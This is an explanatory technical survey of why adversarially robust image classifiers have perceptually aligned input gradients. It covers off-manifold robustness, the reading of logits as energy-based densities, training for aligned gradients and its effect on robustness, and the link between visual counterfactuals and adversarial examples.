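Srinivas and colleagues give two arguments. The first generalises the two-pixel example. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so the penalty splits into two:

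$$\lambda\|\nabla_x f\|_2^2 = \lambda\|P_x \nabla_x f\|_2^2 + \lambda\|P_x^\perp \nabla_x f\|_2^2 .$$

The classification loss uses only training pictures, which lie on the manifold. Reducing the network's on-manifold sensitivity therefore makes the classes harder to separate, while reducing its off-manifold sensitivity does not. The network should lose off-manifold sensitivity first, and any later loss of on-manifold sensitivity should come with lower accuracy.

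The second argument concerns linear models trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The best weights for such a model are a weighted sum of the training pictures. If all the pictures lie in a subspace, the gradient lies in it too, and changes to a picture perpendicular to the subspace don't affect the model's output.

Neither argument proves the claim for deep networks. In the linear model, $a$ and $b$ are separate numbers, but in a deep network the same weights affect the response in all directions, so reducing off-manifold sensitivity may well change the fit. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of this step and rely on experiments.

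### The part of a picture that carries the label

A gradient that lies along the manifold may still highlight the wrong thing. Making the grass behind a dog slightly greener is a realistic change but irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Srinivas and colleagues therefore split each picture into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels such that the remaining pixels, the distractor, have the same distribution in every class. In the earlier picture with a dog in the corner, the 400 corner pixels are the signal and the grass is the distractor. The signal manifold is the set of realistic signals.

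Their second theorem states that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier, one that knows the true density of pictures in each class, lies on the signal manifold. Off the data manifold all these densities are zero and the class probabilities are undefined, so Srinivas and colleagues use slightly blurred densities, like those that a diffusion model learns. By the same use of Bayes' rule that cancelled the grass in the corner example, the gradient is

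$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log p(x \mid j),$$

the score of one class minus the weighted average of the scores of all classes. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.8. If the score at a grass pixel is 0.7 for both classes, the result is $0.7 - (0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.7) = 0$. If the score at a pixel on the snout is 0.5 for dogs and −0.3 for cats, the result is $0.5 - (0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.3) = 0.16$. Only the snout appears in the gradient.

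Besides the definition of a distractor, the proof needs the condition from the corner example that the grass is independent of the animal's appearance. Suppose that dogs in a collection of images have darker fur than cats, and that dim light darkens both the animal and the grass. The grass has the same distribution of brightness with either animal, so it counts as a distractor. But the best classifier has to compare the animal with the grass to tell dark fur from dim light, so its gradient on the grass is not zero.

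The proof also assumes that the scores of all classes run along one shared manifold. To see why this matters, suppose every two-pixel cat picture has $x_2 = 0.1$, every dog picture has $x_2 = -0.1$, and $x_1$ varies in the same way for both. The manifold runs parallel to the first axis at every picture, but only the second pixel separates the classes. With slightly blurred densities, the gradient of the best classifier is perpendicular to the manifold. The second pixel is a useful but non-robust feature, like those in the first explanation. Where such features are strong, robust training moves a network away from the Bayes-optimal classifier and lowers its accuracy.

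Many datasets also have no distractor under this definition. In ordinary MNIST, the whole digit helps predict the label. In datasets with many varied classes, the background usually carries some information about the class, so it belongs to the signal. Srinivas and colleagues accept that, on such datasets, even an ideal classifier's gradient will not single out a small relevant region.

### Weak, intermediate and excessive robustness

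To test this account, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways, including gradient penalties, Gaussian noise and PGD attacks, each at many strengths. They perturbed test images by a fixed $\ell_2$ length, either along the 128 directions their autoencoder had estimated or perpendicular to them, and measured how much the network's outputs changed. They also compared the gradient with the score from a diffusion model.

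| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High | High | Low |
| "Bayes-aligned" robustness | Low | About the same as before | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Declines |

With little or no robust training, networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As robust training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant until high strengths, where it began to fall along with accuracy. This order was expected from the first argument, and it appeared with each type of robust training.

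The result is weaker evidence about the gradient's direction than it might seem, because the estimated manifold has only 128 directions, compared with 2,944 off the manifold. If a gradient pointed in a random direction, equally long small perturbations on and off the manifold would change the output equally, yet 96% of the gradient's squared length would lie off the manifold. For half of it to lie along the manifold, an on-manifold perturbation would have to change the output about 4.8 times as much as an equally long off-manifold one. A network can therefore be less sensitive off the manifold by this test and still have a gradient that lies mostly off it.

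An autoencoder also gives only an approximate manifold. It discards fine texture, for example, so the experiment may count some realistic changes as off-manifold.

On pre-trained ImageNet networks, the gradients became more similar to the score as robustness increased. The decline appeared only on the 64 by 64 version of ImageNet, where Srinivas and colleagues trained excessively robust networks. They suggest that robustness benchmarks should distinguish on-manifold from off-manifold changes, because a network more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier must be insensitive to some differences that matter for classification.

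In a third experiment, which needed no autoencoder or diffusion model, Srinivas and colleagues made pictures that contained an MNIST digit and the letter "A", placed at random above or below the digit. The label depended only on the digit, so the letter was a known distractor. They added noise to either the digit or the letter. Compared with noise on the digit, noise on the letter affected a standard network less and an adversarially trained network much less. This is the most direct evidence for the signal manifold, although a fixed letter on a blank background is far simpler than the background of a photograph.

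### Reading the logits as a density

The similarity between robust gradients and the score suggests a more ambitious explanation, that the classifier contains an approximate model of what images look like. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that one can use the logits $f_y(x)$ of any classifier to define a joint density of pictures and labels:

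$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}.$$

$Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability one. Summing over the labels gives a density for pictures alone, $p(x) = \sum_y e^{f_y(x)} / Z$. Dividing $p(x, y)$ by $p(x)$ gives $p(y \mid x)$, which is the usual softmax, so the classifier makes the same predictions as before.

The density of a picture given a class is $p(x, y)$ divided by the overall probability of that class, which does not depend on the picture. Taking logarithms and differentiating therefore gives

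$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x f_y(x).$$

The input gradient of a class's logit is the score (the gradient of the log density) of the distribution over images that the network implies for that class. Starting from noise and following this gradient moves the image towards regions of higher density under that distribution. Adding fresh noise at each step turns this into Langevin sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a density.

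The literature usually expresses this in terms of energy, the negative logarithm of a density up to a constant, so low energy means high probability. The joint energy is $E(x,y) = -f_y(x)$ and the marginal energy is $E(x) = -\log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$.

These definitions apply to any network, so they do not show that the implied density resembles that of real images. Grathwohl and colleagues trained networks to make the two densities similar. Their method, JEM (joint energy-based model), minimises the ordinary classification loss, and also lowers the marginal energy of real images and raises that of images sampled from the network. A JEM network classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and generated images with an FID of 38.4.

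### Why accuracy cannot determine a logit's gradient

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, used the density reading to question saliency maps. Take any function $g(x)$ of the picture and add it to every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so every prediction stays the same. The gradient of each logit, however, becomes

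$$\nabla_x f_y(x) + \nabla_x g(x).$$

For example, logits of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 10 to both logits leaves these probabilities unchanged but makes the implied density of the picture about 22,000 times as high, if $Z$ is held fixed. If $g$ responds strongly to a face-shaped pattern of pixels, a face will appear in the logit gradient for every class, even in a network that sorts cars from ships.

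Accuracy and robustness therefore do not determine what a logit's gradient looks like. The shift leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged on both clean and attacked pictures, so the network resists exactly the same attacks. The adversarial training objective constrains the differences between logits, and therefore the ratios between class densities, but not the part that all logits share. Unlike a penalty on the gradient of the loss, a penalty on the gradients of individual logits also constrains this shared part.

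This ambiguity cannot explain the original finding that adversarial training makes gradients readable, because Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss, from which any shared part of the logits cancels. But it does affect the CIFAR-10 comparison by Srinivas and colleagues. In their main experiment, they added up the gradients of all ten logits and compared the sum with the score of an unconditional diffusion model, which ignores class labels. Subtracting the average logit from every logit would make this sum zero everywhere without changing any prediction, so the comparison measured a part of the logits that has no effect on the network's decisions. They got similar results with the logit of the predicted class and a diffusion model that takes the class into account, but this logit also contains the shared part. A comparison using log probabilities would avoid the problem.

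The network's behaviour does not entirely determine even the gradient of the loss. Srinivas and Fleuret note that one could add a ripple to the loss. A ripple 0.001 high that repeats rapidly enough can change the gradient greatly while changing the loss by at most 0.001.

### Changing the implied density on purpose

If gradients can look like anything, something other than accuracy must explain why they often have some structure. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that gradients are readable to the extent that the implied density matches the true density. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with an added loss term that improved or worsened the match.

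They used score matching, which compares the gradients of two log densities without requiring either density's value. Up to a constant, its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)\|_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(x)\Big].$$

The first term is small when the implied density is flat at real pictures. The second is low when the density curves downwards around them, so that real pictures lie on peaks. To worsen the match, Srinivas and Fleuret trained another network to make the second term large, which they call anti-score-matching. They also trained one with a plain penalty on the logit gradient.

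They then generated pictures by following each network's logit gradients from random inputs and asked a separately trained classifier to identify the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated pictures identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The anti-score-matched network was more accurate than the score-matched one, but its gradients looked the noisiest and its generated pictures were by far the hardest to identify. None of the networks produced realistic pictures. The ordinary network's implied density was higher for noisy pictures than for real ones.

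The success of the gradient penalty surprised Srinivas and Fleuret, because the penalty does not push the model towards a better density. It is the first term of score matching, and on its own that term is smallest when the density is flat everywhere. They did not explain the result, but the off-manifold account offers a reason, which is that shrinking the gradient mostly removes the part that the classification loss doesn't need, and what remains follows the structure of the data.

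They also tested the gradients as saliency maps by replacing the pixels that each map marked as least important with the average colour. They used maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's input. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks preserved its accuracy better than its own maps did. Better maps can therefore reflect what matters in the images generally, and don't necessarily describe their own networks better. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain a classifier's decisions, but recommend networks trained with one of these two methods if researchers must use them.

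### What adversarial training does to the density

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, applied the density reading to adversarial training. In terms of energy, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L(x, y) = E(x,y) - E(x).$$

An attack that raises the loss tends to raise the joint energy $E(x,y)$. Zhu and colleagues tracked this energy during training on CIFAR-10 and found that each attack raised it and each weight update lowered it again for the attacked pictures. Over many updates, the energy became low and flat around real pictures. The marginal energy $E(x)$ showed no such trend, and the weight updates' effect on it fluctuated around zero. This fits the logit-shift argument, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged.

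Zhu and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on pictures with random noise. When the noise was weak, the pictures these networks generated were hard to recognise. When it was three times as strong, the networks generated recognisable cars, birds and ships, even though their accuracy on clean pictures was almost the same. Random noise rarely points in the directions that raise the energy most, so they describe this training as a blind form of adversarial training that needs larger perturbations.

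They measured the fit of the joint density with the score-matching objective, leaving out its constant, so lower is better. The result was 6.97 for a standard network, 2.83 for an adversarially trained one and 0.33 for JEM. A constant density would score zero and the true density would score below zero, so all three networks did worse than a constant density, and the scores do not show that adversarial training makes the implied density accurate. If the networks used ordinary ReLU units, the second-derivative term would also be zero almost everywhere, and the objective would reflect only the length of the gradient. The improvement is therefore better evidence that the density became flatter than that it fits well.

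Attacks on standard networks show how poor the implied density can be. Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found that these networks assign a higher density to untargeted adversarial examples than to real pictures. Suppose a network gives a picture logits of 5, 0 and 0, and an attack changes them to 3, 12 and 0. The correct class becomes less likely, but the sum of the exponentials, and with it the picture's implied density, grows about a thousandfold. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, extended the analysis to many kinds of attack. They found that targeted attacks, which aim to lower the loss for a chosen wrong class, can instead raise the marginal energy, giving the altered picture a lower implied density than the original.

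Mirza and colleagues also compared eight CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 49% to 71%. More robust networks tended to give real pictures and their attacked versions more similar energies. During standard adversarial training, the two energies stayed close at first, then diverged as the network began to overfit and its error on attacked test pictures rose. TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked pictures, kept the energies close and overfitted less.

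Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, penalised the energy gap directly. This reduced both gradual overfitting and the sudden collapse in robustness that can occur when training uses one-step attacks. Intervening on the gap gives stronger evidence than the correlation did that a smooth energy helps robustness in practice. But a network can be robust without a smooth energy, since adding a suitable $g(x)$ to every logit would create a large gap without reducing robustness.

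A smoother energy also does not guarantee better image generation. In a 2024 study by Mirza and colleagues, a network with 71% robust accuracy, trained on millions of diffusion-generated images, needed more steps to produce meaningful images than an older network with 49%. With the same improved sampling method, the newer network also had a worse FID, 97 compared with 72. Among $\ell_2$-robust versions, the newer network did better, with an FID of 31 compared with 45. Mirza and colleagues suspect that the newer network's TRADES-style loss weakened its generative gradients, but they did not test this separately.

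The starting image mattered even more. Sampling from the newer $\ell_\infty$ network gave an FID of 357 when it started from random noise, but 65 when it started from the kind of blurry, class-specific image that Santurkar and colleagues had used. The poor result from noise does not prove that the implied density is wrong, because sampling can also fail by stopping too soon.

### How to tell the two accounts apart

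The off-manifold and density accounts give the same result for the gradients of an ideal classifier's log probabilities. Each gradient is a difference between class scores, so if the classes share a manifold, the parts that point back towards it cancel. Both accounts also predict that noise training and gradient penalties make gradients more readable.

The two explanations make different predictions about the logits of an image that has left the manifold. If each logit follows a good model of image density, which falls steeply off the manifold, the logit should fall too and its gradient should point back towards realistic images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes the aim of energy-based training in these terms: training images should get low energy, and low-density samples, such as adversarial images, should get high energy. If a logit is instead robust off the manifold, it should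 hardly change there.

For CIFAR-10 one can put a number on the difference. A change of 8/255 to every value has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74. If that change leads straight off a nearly flat manifold, the log density of pictures blurred with $\sigma = 0.5$ falls by

$$\frac{1.74^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} \approx 6.$$

A logit that represented this density would fall by about 6 under random off-manifold noise of that length, while an off-manifold-robust logit would stay nearly constant. The flat energies that Zhu et al. and Mirza et al. observed favour the second possibility, but they are not conclusive, because attacks on a robust network follow its gradient and may run partly along the manifold.

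JEM generates pictures well, but Zhu and colleagues measured its accuracy at only 6.1% under a 20-step PGD attack of size 8/255. A model with a good implied density can therefore produce recognisable images without much adversarial robustness, as the density account predicts. The off-manifold account could still be right about JEM, because it defines robustness by the average change under random noise, and a network can be stable under most such noise yet fail under a worst-case attack. If JEM's logits were highly sensitive to random off-manifold noise, off-manifold robustness could not be necessary for generation.

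## Whether aligned gradients make a model robust

JEM generates recognisable pictures but resists attacks poorly, which raises the question of whether the link between robustness and aligned gradients also runs the other way. The converse claim is that a classifier whose input gradients at ordinary images are perceptually aligned will keep its decisions under every perturbation within a stated budget. It comes in three strengths:

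- **Guarantee.** Aligned gradients at ordinary images are enough to make a classifier robust.
- **Training effect.** Training a classifier to have aligned gradients makes it more robust than ordinary training does.
- **Correlation.** Among existing classifiers, those with better aligned gradients tend to be more robust.

A simple function refutes the guarantee. Several experiments support the training effect, while the correlation depends on which networks one compares.

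### A gradient describes only one point

Take the two-pixel pictures again, in which the second pixel is zero in every realistic picture, and let the sign of

$$f(x) = x_1 \cos(100\pi\, x_2)$$

decide the class. At every realistic picture the gradient is $(1, 0)$, exactly the gradient of the ideal model $f(x) = x_1$. It lies entirely along the manifold, so its off-manifold share is zero. But raising the second pixel by 0.01 changes the cosine from 1 to −1 and reverses the decision on every picture. Any change slightly above 0.005, little more than one brightness step, is enough to flip the sign.

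The effect of a perturbation $\delta$ depends on the gradients along the whole path to the altered picture:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = \int_0^1 \delta \cdot \nabla_x f(x + t\delta)\, dt .$$

For a picture with $x_1 = 1$, the gradient has length 1 at the picture itself and about 314 halfway to the altered picture. A guarantee therefore needs a bound on the gradient's length throughout the neighbourhood, which alignment at the picture alone does not provide. If the score at the picture has size $m$ and the gradient is never longer than $L$ within a distance $r$ of it, no change shorter than both $r$ and $m/L$ can flip the decision.

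Real networks can also have harmless-looking gradients at points where they are vulnerable. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested defensive distillation, which trains one network on the softened outputs of another. On MNIST and on notMNIST, a set of letter images, the distilled network's loss gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which meant FGSM left the images unchanged. The network seemed robust, but it was vulnerable to perturbations made for other networks.

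*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports results for a standard ResNet-50 that fit this pattern. The network withstood a ten-step PGD attack on about 25 of 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The absolute values of its loss gradient's entries added up to 0.03 on average for those pictures and 3,021 for the rest. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which need no gradients, fooled the network on all 10,000.

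These cases concern the length of the gradient, but its direction is no more reliable as a sign of robustness. A shift shared by all the logits can give even a vulnerable network recognisable gradients. In a less contrived case, Aggarwal and colleagues trained weakly robust networks whose gradients looked meaningful, although the networks failed against attacks at the usual perturbation budget.

### Shorter gradients or better directions?

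Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested in 2017 that interpretable models might be hard to attack. Their gradient penalty made networks more resistant to FGSM examples generated for other networks, on MNIST, notMNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The same networks seemed vulnerable to examples generated with their own gradients.

In a pilot study, 11 people looked at altered digits that had already fooled a network. They chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the MNIST digits made with the gradient-penalised network, compared with 2.0% for the standard one. On SVHN the difference was smaller, at 46.3% compared with 40.0%. The penalty acts only on the gradient's length, but both the appearance of the gradients and the robustness changed with it, so the experiment cannot show whether one caused the other.

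Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the gradient's length from its direction in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They reasoned that a network cannot be insensitive to everything and still classify accurately, so it should reserve its limited sensitivity for patterns that people use. Their training loss rewards a high cosine similarity between the gradient of the correct class's logit and a target map, and penalises the gradient's length. The targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, with small values set to zero.

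One control shuffles the pixels of each target, which keeps its values but destroys the image. Another comparison, Jacobian regularisation, reduces the magnitude of the gradients of all the logits and ignores their direction. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.7% |
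| Shorter gradients, no target | 85.4% | 32.3% |
| Shuffled maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 29.2% |
| Maps from a standard network | 84.4% | 28.0% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial training ($\ell_2$, 80/255) | 90.3% | 59.4% |

More than half of the gain over standard training appeared even with shuffled targets, so that part of the gain did not depend on a recognisable pattern. The intact maps added another 17 points. On MNIST, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels. Robust accuracy fell as they shuffled more pixels, even though the gradients became shorter, so gradient length alone can't explain the results.

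The experiment's weakness is that the good targets were gradient maps from an adversarially trained network. These maps contain information about which patterns survive an attack, so the new network may simply have copied some of the first network's robustness. Maps from a standard network did no better than shuffled ones.

### Reference directions without a robust network

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided this circularity. They trained only on unaltered pictures, and no robust network supplied the targets. For every class $j$ they chose a reference direction $g(x, j)$, meant to show how the picture $x$ should change to look more like that class, and minimised

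$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_j \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x z_j(x),\, g(x,j)\big)\Big).$$

The added term depends only on the gradient's direction. Three of the reference directions point from $x$ to a representative of class $j$: an arbitrary training image from the class, the average of all training images in the class, or the nearest image in a limited sample from the class.

The class average shows what such a loss encourages. If a network's logit gradients matched $r_j - x$ everywhere in length as well as direction, where $r_j$ is the average, its logits would be

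$$z_j(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - r_j\|_2^2 + c_j .$$

With equal constants $c_j$, this classifier picks the nearest class average. The term $\|x\|_2^2$ is the same for every class and cancels, so the classifier's decisions are linear in the pixels and have none of the constructed function's ripples. The actual loss applies only at training pictures and ignores the gradient's length, so it encourages the network to resemble such a classifier but doesn't force it to become one.

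Their fourth reference direction comes from a diffusion model. It is the class score minus the score without a class, the same difference that removed the grass in the example of the dog in the corner. The model computes both scores on noisy versions of the picture. With too little noise, the two scores are almost identical, and with too much, the direction has little to do with the original picture.

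Ganz and colleagues first checked that large targeted attacks on the trained networks added recognisable class features to the images. This tests whether the gradients can generate class features, rather than whether they highlight features already present. They then measured robustness with AutoAttack, so the results are less likely to reflect only gradients too small for PGD to follow. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

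| Training | Unaltered pictures | $\ell_2$ attack of 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Towards one image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Towards the nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Towards the diffusion direction | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
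| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All four directions produced substantial robustness, which is good evidence for the training effect. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 12 to 15 points. The best aligned network came close to the adversarially trained ones under the $\ell_2$ attack, but did much worse than the network trained for $\ell_\infty$ attacks under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Under an $\ell_2$ attack twice as large, it did better than both adversarially trained networks, with 30.4% accuracy against 18.8% and 25.3%.

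On STL, which has only 5,000 labelled training pictures, the diffusion direction gave 66.0% accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. Part of this advantage may come from what the diffusion model had learned about images. But the class average, which needs no second network, also did better than adversarial training, at 58.9%. On CIFAR-100, the diffusion direction did about as well as $\ell_2$ adversarial training.

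The choice of direction mattered much more for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, the three simpler directions gave it 14% to 15% accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack and almost none under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. The diffusion direction gave 61.0% under the $\ell_2$ attack, compared with 43.0% for adversarial training from scratch.

Raising $\lambda$ made the generated class features clearer and the networks more robust. Adding the loss to adversarial training also improved robustness. With $\ell_2$ training, it raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% under the $\ell_2$ attack and from 19.6% to 23.5% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.3 points. With TRADES and an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.7% under the $\ell_2$ attack and from 43.5% to 45.8% under the $\ell_\infty$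 attack, and accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose. The gains were larger for the type of attack that the network had not been trained against.

### Gradient training on ImageNet

These experiments used small images and few classes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say that the method of Ganz and colleagues brought only small gains on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In their own study, they used full-size ImageNet images and a Swin Transformer, and tested gradient length and direction separately.

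To shorten the gradients, they penalised the L1 norm of the loss gradient on unaltered images only. To align the gradients' direction with image edges, they rewarded high cosine similarity between a logit's gradient and the image's edge map, without penalising length. They tested the networks' robustness using AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 4/255. The last column gives the correlation between saliency and edge strength on a logarithmic scale.

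| Training | Unaltered pictures | Under attack | Saliency and edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 56.1% | +0.56 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8% | 35.0% | +0.61 |

The gradient penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy. At a perturbation size of 1/255, it was 0.4 points behind. A training step with the penalty took 1.85 seconds, compared with 2.94 for adversarial training with three attack steps and 0.75 for ordinary training.

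The success of the gradient penalty depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function applied between a network's layers. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 reached 30.0% accuracy under attack with GeLU and 30.6% with SiLU, which are both smooth, but only 6.8% with ReLU, which has a kink at zero. With adversarial training, the three versions were within two percentage points of one another.

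Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to abrupt changes in a ReLU network's gradient, which make the penalty hard to minimise by gradient descent. The ReLU network's accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, to 16.9%, so it failed to learn the task under the penalty. This may be one reason earlier attempts with gradient penalties were disappointing.

The edge experiment is closer to the converse claim, that aligned gradients make a model robust. It produced 62% of adversarial training's robust accuracy, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take as evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness. The result is surprising because the edge map is the same for every class. The network could have satisfied the loss by adding the same function of the image to every logit, which would have left it as vulnerable as before.

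One limit on this conclusion is that training the gradients' direction may also have shortened them, which a control with shuffled edge maps would help to rule out. Another is that the edge-aligned network had the highest correlation between saliency and edges but was much less robust than the other two trained networks. So even among networks of the same design, better alignment by this measure does not mean more robustness.

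### Accurate networks and human importance maps

Correlations among existing networks are a separate matter, because most of those networks were not trained for robustness or alignment. In the 2025 ICLR workshop paper *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks tolerate larger perturbations, but that these perturbations fall less on the features people use to recognise objects.

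In their earlier preprint, *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changed the network's decision, then correlated it with a map from ClickMe, a project in which people mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object. More accurate networks tended to require larger perturbations (rank correlation 0.70), but these perturbations tended to agree less with the human maps (−0.53). Most networks either tolerated larger perturbations or had better aligned ones, but not both.

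The increase in tolerance is less certain than the figure suggests. Each attack used only three PGD steps, which can miss shorter perturbations. The Swin-L network in the study by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues was 86.1% accurate after standard training, but AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. Resolution also matters, because the most accurate network in the preprint takes 336 by 336 pixel images, where the same change per pixel has 1.5 times the $\ell_2$ norm it has at 224 by 224.

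Results for other measures of alignment are mixed. Hoak and colleagues found little overall correlation between alignment and robustness, but their benchmarks of sensitivity to texture or shape predicted robustness well. Srinivas and colleagues' three regimes also suggest that no single trend should hold, since the gradients' similarity to the score declines once a model becomes excessively robust.

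Linsley and colleagues also trained 14 networks with harmonisation, which adds a loss that penalises differences between a network's gradient-based importance map and the human ClickMe map for the same picture. The loss compares the two maps at several resolutions, after standardising them and removing negative values. Nearly 200,000 training pictures had ClickMe maps.

A harmonised ResNet-50 tolerated perturbations about 60% as large as those an adversarially trained one tolerated, and was 14 points more accurate on ImageNet. Perturbations for harmonised networks best matched the human maps, for example by distorting a monkey's face and leaving the background alone. Those for adversarially trained networks changed the background at least as much as the object. Feng and colleagues likewise report that both methods improve tolerance and alignment, but only harmonisation preserves accuracy.

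The better agreement with human maps is partly built in, because harmonisation trains gradients to match ClickMe maps and the attack then follows those gradients. The gain in tolerance is more informative because the loss does not directly reward it. This gain supports the idea that training for aligned gradients improves robustness, here using maps from people instead of a robust network or a diffusion model, but its size is uncertain because the attack used only three steps.

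## Visual counterfactuals computed from a robust classifier

Attacks that measure robustness look for a small change to a picture that alters the network's decision. People who ask for an explanation often want something similar. An applicant refused a loan may learn more from hearing that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have been enough than from seeing the bank's formula. Such a statement is called a counterfactual explanation. The equivalent for an image classifier is a visual counterfactual, a realistic, limited change to the picture that changes the decision to a chosen class.

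### One objective with two uses

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. For a model $f$ with fixed weights, an original input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, they solve

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_\lambda \; \lambda \big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term is small when the model gives the desired output, and the second when the new input is close to the original. In practice, they solve for $x'$ repeatedly and increase $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. For tables of personal data, they suggest the distance

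$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of column $k$, a measure of how much that column varies between people. A sum of absolute differences favours solutions that change only a few columns.

Wachter and colleagues tested the objective on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance test and race. With ordinary squared distance, the optimiser lowered one student's prediction to the average by reducing the earlier grade from 3.1 to 3.0 and changing the race entry from 0 to 0.3. No real person could have that entry, since only 0 and 1 have a meaning, but the change shows that the prediction depends on race. The researchers warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect.

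If the inputs are pixels and $d$ is the $\ell_2$ distance, the same objective describes a targeted adversarial attack. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derives upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

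### Distance, realism or meaning

Wachter and colleagues proposed two differences that could explain why the loan example is informative and a panda with invisible noise is not, even if the mathematics is the same. First, standard attacks make small changes to many variables, while a useful explanation changes only a few. Second, adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible state of the world.

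Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both proposals. Changing a single pixel, the sparsest possible change, often causes a misclassification but explains nothing. Adversarial images can also fool a classifier even after being printed and photographed, so they can exist in the real world. Browne and Swift argue that counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples because they change something meaningful to people, such as an applicant's income rather than the redness of one pixel. They conclude that counterfactuals will explain image classifiers only if the inputs carry meaning or researchers can find meaning in the hidden units, for example in a unit that responds to hubcaps.

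Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that adversarial examples also exist for meaningful inputs. For example, an applicant might get a loan by claiming to own two more pets than they do. Freiesleben instead distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the true label: an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A perfect digit classifier would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 altered until it becomes a 9, which the classifier would correctly label as a 9.

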